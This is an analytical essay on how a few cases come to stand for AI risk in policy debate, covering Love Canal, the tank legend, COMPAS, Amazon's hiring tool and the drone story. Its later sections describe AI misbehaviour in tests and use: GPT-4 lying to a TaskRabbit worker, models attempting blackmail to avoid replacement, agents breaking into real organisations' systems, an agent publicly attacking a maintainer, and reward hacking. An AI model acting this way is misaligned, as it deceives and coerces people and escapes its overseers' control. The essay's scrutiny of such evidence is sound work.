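Congress had not turned any of this into law by late November. Some of the obstacles were old. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. California's governor, Newsom, moved faster. Amid alarm over rogue AI incidents, he ordered new safety rules that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

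The AI Kill Switch Act was still in committee in late November, although Lieu hoped to pass it before the new Congress took office in January. As introduced, it might not cover the breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill counts an incident only if it occurs outside structured testing, and applies only to systems offered to others. The breach began in a structured test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. A court or regulator might decide that the incident was no longer part of the test once the agents entered Hugging Face's systems, but the bill might still not apply because the model was unreleased.

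## Canonical examples: how a few cases came to stand for AI risk

A canonical example is a case repeated so often that it stands for a whole class of AI risk, usually without its original details. The Hugging Face breach may become one if people keep retelling it. Some canonical examples are real incidents, some are events that never happened, and some are laboratory demonstrations, such as the test in which GPT-4 misled a worker on the job site TaskRabbit.

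### How repetition makes a belief plausible

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) explains how a fear can spread much further than the evidence warrants. An availability cascade begins when some people express a belief, often after a striking event. Others who know little about the subject take this as evidence and adopt the belief too. Some people who doubt it keep quiet because disagreeing would make them look callous or foolish. As more people repeat the belief and fewer question it, supporting examples come to mind more easily and objections less so.

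A few cases can come to stand for AI risk even when everyone involved is reasonable. A legislator who knows nothing about hiring software learns something when three colleagues say it discriminates against women. But if all three read the same article, the legislator would be wrong to count their statements as three pieces of evidence.

Campaigners often supply the examples. Kuran and Sunstein call them "availability entrepreneurs", a term that covers companies and officials as well as activists. For instance, businesses that want limits on lawsuits publicise unusually large damages awards. Many campaigners sincerely believe what they say, partly because the people around them do too.

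A fear can become widespread without a cascade. If millions of people see a plane crash on the news and each becomes afraid of flying, they are reacting to the crash, not to one another. One sign that a canonical example has spread through a cascade is that people who retell it cite other retellings instead of the original source.

### The dispute over Love Canal

Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, an abandoned waterway in Niagara Falls, New York. The Hooker Chemical Company dumped more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste there, covered it with dirt and sold the land to the school board for a dollar. Houses and a school went up around the canal, which overflowed in 1976 after years of heavy rain. The local press soon reported that residents feared for their health. Lois Gibbs, who lived nearby, organised her neighbours and worked hard to keep the subject in the news, once by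 taking a child's coffin and an adult's coffin to the state capitol.

Kuran and Sunstein report that contrary evidence made little difference. When a study reported chromosome damage in 11 of 36 residents, the *New York Times* put it on the front page before the government's scientific review. A panel appointed by the governor endorsed none of the reports of serious health effects, but this had no noticeable effect. People who urged caution risked being accused of a cover-up. Hundreds of families moved out at public expense. In 1980 Congress created the Superfund programme to clean up abandoned waste sites, and by 1994 it had allocated $13.6 billion to the programme. Kuran and Sunstein thought that better diets and more exercise would have saved far more lives for less money, since nobody had proved that Love Canal posed a significant risk to anyone.

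Later studies give them some support. *Cancer Incidence among Former Love Canal Residents* (Gensburg, Pantea and colleagues, 2009) found 304 cancers among 5,052 people between 1979 and 1996, about 5 percent fewer than expected from rates in the rest of the state, excluding New York City. Bladder and kidney cancers were each more than 40 percent above the expected number, but the cases were so few that this could be due to chance. The team's earlier study, *Mortality among Former Love Canal Residents* (2008), found no difference in overall death rates. In an editorial, *The Love Canal Story Is Not Finished* (2009), the environmental health researcher Richard Clapp replied that heart attack deaths had been higher than expected, and that the residents were still fairly young when the study ended.

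The fear of a health disaster now looks exaggerated, but it may have had some basis. The cancer study left out everyone diagnosed before 1979 and had only rough estimates of each person's exposure. The evacuation also ended the exposure, so nobody can say what would have happened if the families had stayed.

*Publicity, Pressure, and Environmental Legislation* (Wilson and Fuchs, 2009) defends campaigns like the one at Love Canal. Congress can argue about a real problem for years, and opponents can always ask for more research. Wilson and Fuchs argue that public pressure breaks the deadlock, and they credit it with Superfund, the ban on the pesticide DDT and the Oil Pollution Act. Kuran and Sunstein partly agree. They write that campaigns can draw attention to neglected problems, and that the Environmental Protection Agency was already drafting a law on waste dumps before Love Canal became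 national news.

Neither paper can show how often such campaigns do more good than harm, because the examples in each were chosen to suit its argument. Kuran and Sunstein admit in a footnote ("We plead guilty!") that they are using vivid cases to persuade readers of the power of vivid cases. Whether a campaign was worthwhile depends largely on how serious the problem was.

### The neural network and the tanks

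One of the oldest canonical examples in AI is probably a legend. In a version that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart published in 1992, the US Army trained a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to recognise tanks partly hidden among trees. It did well even on photographs held back from its training, but failed completely on new pictures taken in the same woods. Someone then realised that the network had learned to recognise the weather, because the original pictures with tanks came from a sunny day and those without tanks from a cloudy one.

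The brothers called this story a "legend", but Hubert Dreyfus repeated it as fact, in very similar words, in a book the same year. Jeff Kaufman noted the change in *Detecting Tanks* (2015), his search for the story's source.

The writer Gwern Branwen collected dozens of versions of the tank story in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*. In some, the network has to tell American tanks from Russian ones. It may rely instead on clouds, shadows or the way someone developed the film, and the researchers may discover this within hours or only after an embarrassing demonstration to the military. Nobody who tells the story names the researchers or cites a report by them.

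Branwen traces the tank story to the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. In a 2013 email, Fredkin recalled a talk in Los Angeles about half a century earlier, at which someone described a network that could detect tanks in a picture. Fredkin said that the picture with tanks had obviously been taken on a sunny day and the other on a cloudy day. He suggested that the network might only be telling bright pictures from dim ones, and there is no record that anyone checked whether it was.

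The talk may have been about a project that the engineers Laveen Kanal and Neil Randall described in a 1964 paper. According to Kanal, their system worked well enough that the Army classified the final reports, so they could not publish results that might have answered the criticism. This account is plausible but depends on one man's memory after 50 years and on Branwen's guess about which talk he heard. If it is right, people retold a question as if it were a finding.

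The tank story has spread mainly through textbooks, lectures and journalism, and no well-known hearing or official report relies on it. But the AI Incident Database lists it as "Image Classification of Battle Tanks". The entry describes the story as potentially apocryphal, but anyone who measured the number of incidents by counting entries would include it.

Failures like the one in the story do happen. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, whom Branwen quotes, once led a project to recognise 54 kinds of insect. Students photographed the specimens in alcohol, one kind at a time, and the bubbles in the alcohol differed from day to day. The program seemed surprisingly accurate until an analysis showed that it relied on the bubbles rather than the insects. Dietterich was embarrassed to have made "the oldest mistake in the book (even if it was apocryphal)".

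In another popular example, a program is said to have learned to tell wolves from dogs by looking for snow in the background. The researchers trained this flawed program on purpose, to test whether people would spot the problem when shown an explanation of its decisions, but others left that out and retold the laboratory demonstration as an accident.

Branwen thinks people should stop telling the tank story. It doesn't show how common such failures are, and it suggests that AI systems fail in obvious, even funny, ways. Modern image programs usually learn from far more varied pictures, and standard checks would probably reveal one that only measured brightness. The insect project is a better example of the same lesson because it happened and someone can explain how the team found the error.

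### The COMPAS scores

COMPAS is a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In May 2016 Julia Angwin and three colleagues at ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, published *Machine Bias*, an investigation of its use in Broward County, Florida. *Machine Bias* opens with a young Black woman who had taken a child's bicycle and scooter, and a white man with a conviction for armed robbery who had shoplifted some tools. COMPAS rated the woman as high risk and the man as low risk, but two years later only the man had been charged with new crimes.

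Two people chosen for contrast do not show how often this happens, but ProPublica also compared the scores of several thousand defendants with their records over the next two years. Very few canonical examples include a count like this. In the table, "higher risk" means a medium or high score, and "reoffended" means the person was charged with a new crime.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
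|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| Rated higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Rated low risk, among those who did reoffend | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Reoffended, among those rated higher risk | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

ProPublica emphasised the second and third rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have been rated higher risk, while white defendants who reoffended were much more likely than black ones to have been rated low risk. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that July by citing the measure in the last row. In both groups, about six in ten people rated higher risk went on to reoffend.

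People who retell the case often leave out Northpointe's reply, and some mistakenly say that the program was twice as likely to be wrong about Black defendants. Counting both kinds of error, it was wrong about 36 percent of Black defendants and 33 percent of white ones. The large difference between the two groups was in which kind of error the program made.

Within a few months, researchers proved that the two sides' demands generally can't both be met. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan published one version of the proof, and Alexandra Chouldechova published another. An example with invented numbers illustrates Chouldechova's version. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 people in group A will reoffend, and 400 of 1,000 in group B. A program flags 60 percent of the future reoffenders in each group, and 60 percent of the people it flags in each group do reoffend.

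In group A, the program correctly flags 300 people. If they are 60 percent of everyone flagged, it wrongly flags another 200, which is 40 percent of the 500 people in the group who would not have reoffended. In group B, it correctly flags 240 people and wrongly flags 160, which is 27 percent of the 600 who would not have reoffended. The program meets Northpointe's standard exactly and misses the same share of reoffenders in both groups, but still fails ProPublica's test.

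The general formula is

wrongly flagged share = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × (1 − m)

where p is the share of the group who reoffend, v is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and m is the share of reoffenders whom the program misses. If v and m are the same for two groups but p differs, the wrongly flagged shares must differ too, unless the program flags nobody wrongly or catches no reoffenders at all.

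A policymaker who has heard only ProPublica's figures might order the company to fix its program. But as long as the measured rates of reoffending differ, no fix can equalise all of these measures in a program that makes mistakes. Somebody has to decide which errors are worse, and a legislature is better placed to do that than a software company. The proof also does not show that COMPAS was fair. The figures record new charges rather than new crimes, so if police watch Black neighbourhoods more closely, some of the difference in measured reoffending may come from policing.

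The Wisconsin Supreme Court handled the case more carefully than most people who retell it. In *State v. Loomis*, decided in July 2016, the court cited ProPublica's analysis but still let judges consider COMPAS scores at sentencing. It required reports containing the scores to include a warning to judges that some studies had raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rated minority offenders as higher risk.

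Later researchers found fault with both sides. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported that COMPAS was no more accurate than volunteers recruited online who had read a short description of each defendant. In 2019 the economist Matias Barenstein found that ProPublica had wrongly kept some reoffenders in its data, which inflated the overall rate of reoffending from about 36 to 45 percent. The mistake had little effect on the contrast in ProPublica's two error rates, but it made higher-risk ratings look more reliable than they were, which had helped Northpointe.

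### Amazon's recruiting tool

In October 2018 Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters, citing five people familiar with the project, reported that Amazon had abandoned an experimental program for rating job applicants. A team had trained the program on ten years of résumés, most of them from men, and it gave each applicant between one and five stars. By 2015 the team had noticed that the program marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. The engineers corrected for those terms but could not be sure that the program would not discriminate in other ways.

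Most retellings leave out that the program also recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, almost at random, which was another reason to end the project. They also leave out the uncertainty about whether the program affected anyone. Dastin's sources said that recruiters had looked at its recommendations and never relied on them alone, but Amazon said its recruiters had never used it to evaluate candidates.

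The White House repeated these omissions in its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), a set of principles for protecting the public from automated systems. The *Blueprint* described a hiring tool that "rejected women applicants for spurious and discriminatory reasons". Reuters had not reported that the tool rejected anybody. The *Blueprint* thus presented an experiment that the company's own staff had found to be biased as an incident that harmed real applicants.

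No outside researcher has tested Amazon's program, so the only evidence about it is still one news report. Studies of other systems suggest the program is a poor guide to hiring software in general. In 2024 Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan had three language models match résumés to job descriptions, changing only the names. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85 percent of the tests and women's names in only 11 percent. But in a 2025 study, Jiafu An and colleagues had five well-known chatbot models score about 361,000 invented résumés, and women generally scored higher than equally qualified men, while Black men scored lower.

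A regulator who had only Amazon's program in mind might test hiring software only for bias against women, which would have missed the lower scores for Black men. One strength of the case as an example is that it gives people a memorable story about a hidden kind of bias. The program's behaviour became public only because insiders talked to a reporter.

### The drone that killed nobody

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a drone trained to destroy anti-aircraft missile sites. It earned points for each site it destroyed, but a human operator sometimes told it not to attack. "It killed the operator," Hamilton said, as quoted in DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI-enabled drone*. In his account, when the drone's trainers deducted points for killing the operator, it destroyed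 the tower that relayed the operator's orders.

Hamilton had said that this took place in a simulation, but people soon began to leave that detail out. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* (2023) quotes a widely shared tweet saying that the Air Force had trained the drone and that "The AI then started attacking the human operators." The tweet mentioned a simulation only in an attached screenshot.

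On 2 June the Royal Aeronautical Society, which had hosted the conference and published a summary of the talk, added a correction in which Hamilton said he had misspoken and the story was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. An Air Force spokesperson said the service had run no such simulation and the remarks "were meant to be anecdotal", according to Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report 'Anecdotal'*. Full Fact could not establish where the thought experiment came from. Hamilton's explanation is hard to reconcile with his original words, which included "We were training it in simulation", but nobody has produced evidence that the simulation took place.

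This story sounded official even without a hearing or a government report, because the official in charge of testing the Air Force's AI told it himself. His position was a good reason to take the story seriously at first, but not to keep believing it after he withdrew it.

Researchers have often seen a milder version of the behaviour. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst who helped write Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons, told DefenseScoop about a program that learned to pause Tetris just before losing. Branwen also lists a program that played a boat-racing game by circling to hit targets for points and never finished the race. These cases support only part of Hamilton's story. Both programs exploited badly chosen goals, as the drone supposedly did, but neither had to understand that a person was in its way, and Scharre said that surprises of this kind rarely involve such understanding.

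### What a correction achieves

The drone story was corrected about as quickly and clearly as a story can be. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's AI centre, told DefenseScoop that the corrections had helped but the damage was done. He thought people who already distrusted the military had moved from believing it happened to believing it could have happened. Hamilton's own correction encouraged that belief by calling the scenario "a plausible outcome". Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official, instead saw the thought experiment as a sign of how seriously the department took safety.

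Shanahan was giving an impression without having measured anyone's beliefs. In *Learning From False Stories*, Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) measured what remains after a correction. They told 1,500 people online about invented companies, each with a number of positive and negative evaluations from analysts, and asked them to estimate the percentage that were positive. Before participants learned anything, their best guess was 50%.

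For each company, participants then saw one analyst's recommendation, either alone or with a story, such as a glowing description of the company's leaders. They knew there was an even chance that the recommendation was about a different company and therefore useless. After making a first estimate, they learned whether it was useless and estimated again. If it was, the right answer was 50. Answers closer to the truth gave participants a better chance of winning $30.

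The table shows how far the final estimates remained from 50, in the direction of the useless recommendation. It includes two follow-up experiments with other participants.

| | Recommendation alone | Recommendation with a story |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 1.3 points | 4.2 points |
| People knew it was useless before they saw it | 0.5 points | 3.5 points |
| Neutral story | 0.8 points | 1.7 points |

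The second row is the most worrying for anyone who relies on disclaimers, because people shifted their estimates about as much even when they knew from the start that the story was about another company. Making the correction more prominent didn't remove the effect, so people weren't simply overlooking it. In another experiment, people were slightly more confident in their estimates after a useless story than after a useless recommendation alone.

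Musolff and colleagues suggest that a story about one company brings similar companies to mind, which changes people's general impression of companies. When people learn that the story is irrelevant, they discard what they learned from it about that company but keep the general impression. If this is right, someone who hears the drone story and then the correction may stop believing the simulation happened but still feel more strongly that military AI turns on its operators.

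Neutral stories, which described a company's industry and offices without praise or criticism, had no clear extra effect, which fits this explanation. But the estimate was imprecise. The difference between a neutral story and no story was 0.9 points, with a plausible range from slightly below zero to 2.4. Persuasive stories that were also presented as text made a difference of 2.4 points in the main experiment, so the neutral stories' effect could plausibly have been as large. Plain stories may well be easier to set aside, but this experiment is not enough to show that they are.

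The effects are also small, about 4 points on a 100-point scale, and may not carry over to AI policy. The participants were not officials, had no prior opinions about the invented companies, and answered within minutes. A legislator may hear a story many times before hearing the correction once, or may never hear the correction. The effect would then be larger, unless staff had looked the story up.

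Giving people a replacement for a discredited story may work better than only retracting it. In 1994 the psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report blamed paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. Many readers still used the paint and gas to explain the fire, but they did so less when the correction also supplied another cause, such as arson. Likewise, officials who learn that the tank story is probably a legend could hear about Dietterich's insects instead, and those who have heard about the drone could hear about the boat that never finished its race.

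## Laboratory tests and imagined scenarios as evidence

Nobody knows of a military AI that really killed its operator, so no true story can replace the drone story for officials who stop believing it. There are also no known cases of most of the severe harms that worry some researchers, such as an epidemic that someone designs with AI or a lasting loss of human control over AI systems. When Lord Fairfax put down a question on AI safety for debate in the British parliament in January 2026, he cited a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic security service, about "potential future risks", according to the House of Lords Library.

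People who want governments to act before such harms occur have few or no incidents to point to. They can cite expert opinion or past treaties, but their concrete examples are mostly laboratory demonstrations and hypothetical scenarios. Using these is legitimate, just as carmakers crash cars on purpose to find a weak door before a driver is killed. But policymakers still have to decide how much a test or scenario reveals about the world outside it.

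### The step from a test to ordinary use

The usual argument is short: a model did this in a test, so models may do it in use. It depends on four premises.

1. The behaviour was real, meaning that the model did what people say it did.
2. The behaviour was the model's own, and the researchers neither carried it out nor asked for it.
3. The setting resembles one in which people use such models.
4. The behaviour recurs in repeated trials, and preferably in other models and other versions of the test.

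How many of these an advocate needs depends on what "may" means. One run that satisfies the first two is enough to show that a model can do something. A claim that models are likely to do it needs all four, and also an estimate of how often the situation in the test arises. Suppose a model misbehaves in 96 percent of cases when it faces a certain dilemma, and that one use in a million involves that dilemma. The model would then misbehave about once in every million uses because of it, which sounds negligible. With a billion uses a day, though, it would happen about 960 times a day. (Apart from the 96 percent, which comes from a real test, these figures are invented.)

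### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it described a test in which the model got a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block automated programs. The worker asked whether he was talking to a robot, and GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment. Vice's *GPT-4 Hired Unwitting TaskRabbit Worker* reported that the model had deceived a real person "to get what it wanted done", but noted that some details were unclear.

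The evaluators at ARC Evals, which later became METR, supplied many of those details in *The TaskRabbit example*. They wrote that the example had received "more attention than we anticipated" and released a transcript with the account details and exact prompts removed.

The transcript confirms the first premise, that GPT-4 lied to a real worker. Just before answering him, the model wrote that it should not reveal it was a robot and should make up an excuse.

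GPT-4 came up with the lie it told the TaskRabbit worker, but not the plan to hire one. The researchers instructed it to hire a person and gave it a TaskRabbit account, a debit card with $250 and the fake name Mary Brown, so it was already posing as a woman called Mary before the worker asked anything. GPT-4 had no browsing tool, so a researcher typed and clicked for it and described the resulting pages. When the model needed to get past another CAPTCHA, it proposed delegating the job to a copy of itself. The researcher deleted this idea and wrote in a hint that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. ARC Evals explained that it let people help when the model was stuck for reasons that seemed fairly trivial, because it wanted to explore abilities just beyond those of existing models.

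The setting was partly realistic, with a real website and a real worker, but hardly anyone was using GPT-4 in this way in 2023. The transcript covers only one run, so it can't show whether the behavior recurs. That run failed because the CAPTCHA expired before the model was ready to submit the worker's second answer, and the researcher ended the test.

The TaskRabbit case shows that GPT-4, a 2023 model, could invent a plausible lie for a stranger without anyone telling it to lie. It doesn't show that GPT-4 thought of hiring someone or could have done so alone, but people often retell it that way. *Modern-day Ghost Stories* quotes a later account in which the model "was able to hire a human through TaskRabbit" and then lied. The essay raises the question of how a program that could not pass a CAPTCHA had used an online payment system. A person had operated the website for it.

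Agents now operate browsers and other software themselves, so the fact that GPT-4 needed help is not reassuring. A single run of a model from 2023 also doesn't show how readily a current one would lie.

### The blackmail test

A 2025 test is much better documented. For Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, researchers had 16 models from several developers each handle email at an invented company. Emails revealed that an executive was about to replace the model and that he was having an affair. In the main version, the researchers also gave the model a goal that conflicted with the company's new direction. For some of the models, the table gives the share of 100 runs in which the model attempted blackmail.

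| Model | Conflicting goal and threat of replacement | Threat of replacement only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The table's other two columns matter as much as the first, which is the one people remember. Without a threat or a conflicting goal, none of the 16 models blackmailed anyone. When the researchers removed only the conflicting goal, GPT-4.1's blackmail rate fell from 80 percent to zero, while Claude Opus 4's barely changed. A legislator who hears that "AI models blackmail people 80 or 90 percent of the time" would probably be surprised by the rest of the table, because that figure is true of only one version of one scenario.

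At a House hearing on 25 June 2025, Representative Neal Dunn described the case to Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic (US Congress, 2025). Dunn stressed that it was an experiment, though he seemed unsure whether the model was ChatGPT or Claude. He worried that his own computer might turn on him and use his banking data, and asked whether he should be concerned.

Clark told Dunn not to worry, because AI companies do this research and publish it. He then suggested studying Chinese models for the same behaviour. Dunn replied, "I am not sure I feel a lot better". Clark's answer gave reason to think that Congress would hear about such behaviour in American models, but it did not address how likely the behaviour was. He gave no rates and did not mention that the models had behaved well without the threat or the conflicting goal.

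Seven months later the Bishop of Hereford used the case in the House of Lords to support an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. According to Hansard (2026), the official record of debates, he said that "early experimental examples of super AI" had threatened to blackmail their programmers when someone proposed to switch them off. He called the examples experimental, but even their developers did not call these models superintelligent, and he did not mention that the company and its staff were fictional. In the same debate Baroness Neville-Jones mentioned "an instance" in which an AI program had escaped onto the internet. She gave no name, date or source, so her listeners could not check whether it was an incident, a test or a story.

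### The objection that researchers built the result

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, called a study of AI blackmail irresponsible in a 2026 Fox Business interview, *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios*. He said the researchers had revised the prompt more than 200 times to get a headline. He thought they had left blackmail as "the only logical result", so the model was in effect following instructions. He added that nobody had seen such behaviour outside a test in the year since the study.

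Much of this is right, and Anthropic reported it first. Its researchers revised the scenarios repeatedly to make two of its own models more likely to misbehave. They removed honest alternatives, for instance by making the rest of the board unreachable. They also warned that mentioning the affair so close to the threat might have prompted the models to use it. They knew of no such case in real use, and wrote that their results did not suggest models were prone to blackmail people spontaneously.

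The claim about instructions is weaker. Nobody told the models to blackmail anyone. When the researchers explicitly told Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage, it still blackmailed in 37 percent of runs, down from 96 percent. The researchers tuned the scenario on Claude models, but models from other companies blackmailed at similar rates.

Another possible explanation is that the models recognised the test and did what they thought it called for. In a further 500 runs, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether the situation was real. It blackmailed in 6.5 percent of the 324 runs where it stated that it was in a test, and in 55.1 percent of the 107 runs where it stated that the situation was real. If the model had blackmailed only because it thought it was being tested, one would expect the opposite pattern. But, as Anthropic acknowledged, what a model writes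 about its reasons may not be what drives its behaviour, so the result weakens this explanation without ruling it out.

Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's stress-testing of alignment, considers the second column of the table the most worrying. The models in those runs had no larger goal to protect, and he concludes that they resorted to blackmail purely to stay online. In the published report, the researchers were less certain and suspected a mixture of self-preservation, bad reasoning about the company's interests and distrust of the set-up. Several models hardly ever blackmailed in those conditions, so the finding applies to particular models, not to AI in general.

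The scenario's lack of realism is a separate issue. *AIs will be used in unhinged configurations* argues that real deployments also contain plenty of strange situations, because people write odd prompts and the software around a model has bugs. That is plausible, so a contrived test isn't necessarily irrelevant. But the argument doesn't show how often a real situation would combine a threat, a secret and no honest way out. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, sensibly tells policymakers that these are "stress tests, not ordinary interactions" and do not mean that models in use today have malicious aims.

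### The comparison with talking apes

The most thorough criticism of such tests comes from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that runs many of them itself. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on "scheming", a model's covert pursuit of goals its developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language.

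A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and became famous for signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Researchers collected feats like this from apes they had raised almost like children, but did not count how often the apes produced meaningless combinations. The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped to show that his own chimpanzee, Nim, could form sentences. When he went through the recordings systematically, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without noticing. Nim's longest sequence was 16 signs begging for an orange. The research funding disappeared after Terrace published his results.

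Summerfield and colleagues see the same faults in research on scheming: too many anecdotes, too few control conditions, vague theories and language that treats models as if they had human motives. They suggest that much of the alarm comes from frightening cover stories. If researchers told a model to recommend one dessert but also told it that another was better, nobody would be alarmed to see it waver, although the conflict has the same form as one between finishing a task and shutting down. They also compare a model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without being likely to commit violence offstage.

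Their criticism fits the TaskRabbit case well. They point out that a researcher, not GPT-4, proposed using the site and did the browsing. They also missed some of the evidence, since they wrote that the transcript was not public. Their criticism fits the blackmail test less well. The researchers who ran that test reported a rate for each model, included a control condition, and described the test's artificiality prominently, not just in an appendix. But the test lacked a dull version of the same dilemma, which would have shown how much the results depended on the drama.

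The comparison with an actor is also limited, because an actor's gun is a prop, while a model with access to a company's email would send a real threat. The threat would be just as serious for the executive who received it if the model was playing a role. Role-play still matters for prediction, because if the behaviour depends on a dramatic set-up, it should be rare in an ordinary office.

Summerfield and colleagues anticipated the argument that an anecdote is enough to reveal a worst case. They answered that one bad line call doesn't show whether a tennis player cheats or just made a mistake. This is a good answer for judging how a model tends to behave, but a weaker one if a company has claimed that its model never breaks a certain rule, since a single clear violation refutes that claim. Summerfield and colleagues conceded that models, unlike chimpanzees, are improving quickly, so waiting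 for every control condition has a drawback. They stressed that they wanted better evidence because they took the risk seriously.

### What 2026 has added

Anthropic has since studied why its models blackmailed. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) concluded that safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, so it did not adequately cover situations where a model acts as an agent. The paper hypothesises that in those situations the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs often do in science fiction. One experiment supports this: training a model on invented stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the misbehaviour, although the stories did not mention blackmail.

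This supports Summerfield and colleagues' explanation, but the risk remains, because the gap in training was real and nobody had noticed it before the test. It also shows how quickly a measured rate can go out of date. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero after training on similar scenarios, but Kutasov and colleagues found that in different situations it still misbehaved much more often than some later models. Policymakers who hear only the old 96 percent figure will be too alarmed about blackmail, though the new figure alone may leave them too calm about other misbehaviour.

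Real incidents have begun to provide evidence that the tests could not. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent called MJ Rathbun, which had offered some code to a widely used software project. When a volunteer who maintained the project rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. The third premise needs no argument here because this was ordinary use. The second is harder to judge than in a laboratory because the person who set up the agent may have shaped how it behaved. The case resembles the blackmail test, but the agent had no secret to threaten the volunteer with and stood to lose only a piece of code. The incident makes Sacks's reassurance less comforting, but a single case can't show how often agents behave this way.

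Other events of 2026 began as tests. According to a letter from members of Congress (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026), Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations, in incidents going back to April. CFO Dive reports that the company found the incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 runs of cybersecurity tests after OpenAI disclosed its models' part in the Hugging Face breach. If each incident was a single run, the rate is about one in 47,000 runs. This rate applies only to tests in which models were supposed to practise hacking, so it can't be used to estimate the risk from a model that answers customers' emails.

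### Films and forecasts

Imagined scenarios have no trials to count, so the four premises don't apply to them. People often say that a film or story changed a leader's mind, but these claims are anecdotes that need checking.

The best-supported example is *WarGames*, a 1983 film in which a teenager dials into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. The journalist Fred Kaplan tells the story in his 2016 book *Dark Territory*. President Reagan watched the film at Camp David the weekend it opened. A few days later, he asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General John Vessey, whether such a thing could happen. Vessey looked into it and reported that the problem was much worse than Reagan thought. Fifteen months later, Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers.

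Reagan's question and the directive are both well documented. Kaplan reasonably infers that the question led to the directive, but experts had been warning about the problem since the 1960s, and one of them, Willis Ware, had advised the film's writers. The evidence from Congress is more direct. A House subcommittee played a clip from *WarGames* at a hearing in September 1983, and the next year, in a report on a computer crime bill, a committee called the film's hacking a realistic representation of what a home computer could do. But teenagers from Milwaukee had broken into dozens of computers in the summer of 1983, and one of them testified at the hearing, so nobody can say how much of the resulting law is due to the film and how much to the teenagers.

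The evidence that a film shaped President Biden's AI policy is much weaker. In October 2023 his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible, Dead Reckoning Part One*, in which the villain is a rogue AI. Reed said that if Biden had not already been worried, the film gave him plenty more to worry about. Biden signed a long executive order on AI that week, and people have linked the two events ever since. But he had met the heads of the leading AI companies in May, and on 21 July, nine days after the film opened in American cinemas, the White House announced that it was preparing the order. The film may have strengthened a concern he already had, but there is no evidence that it changed the order.

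*AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, is a forecast written as a story. A company automates its own research, its AI systems soon surpass people, and a race with China discourages caution. In one of the two endings, the AI kills nearly everyone. Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read the scenario. When Douthat asked whether the government might have to pause AI development, Vance said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause. Two months later the administration published an AI plan that mostly aimed to speed development up. If the scenario influenced that plan, it is hard to tell in which direction, since a reader could take the story as a reason to slow down or to try to win the race.

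*AI 2027* presents one plausible path, and some of its authors expected events to take longer. Its exact dates make it easier to criticise, but they can also lead readers into the conjunction error, which is judging a detailed scenario more likely than a broader one that includes it.

Fiction also came up at the hearing where Dunn raised the blackmail test. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi opened the hearing with a clip from *The Matrix* and a warning about a "rogue AI army", according to an account quoted in Zvi's *Congress Asks Better Questions*. Only the experiment was evidence, but without its rates and conditions it could easily have left much the same impression as the film.

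### What a committee should hear with a demonstration

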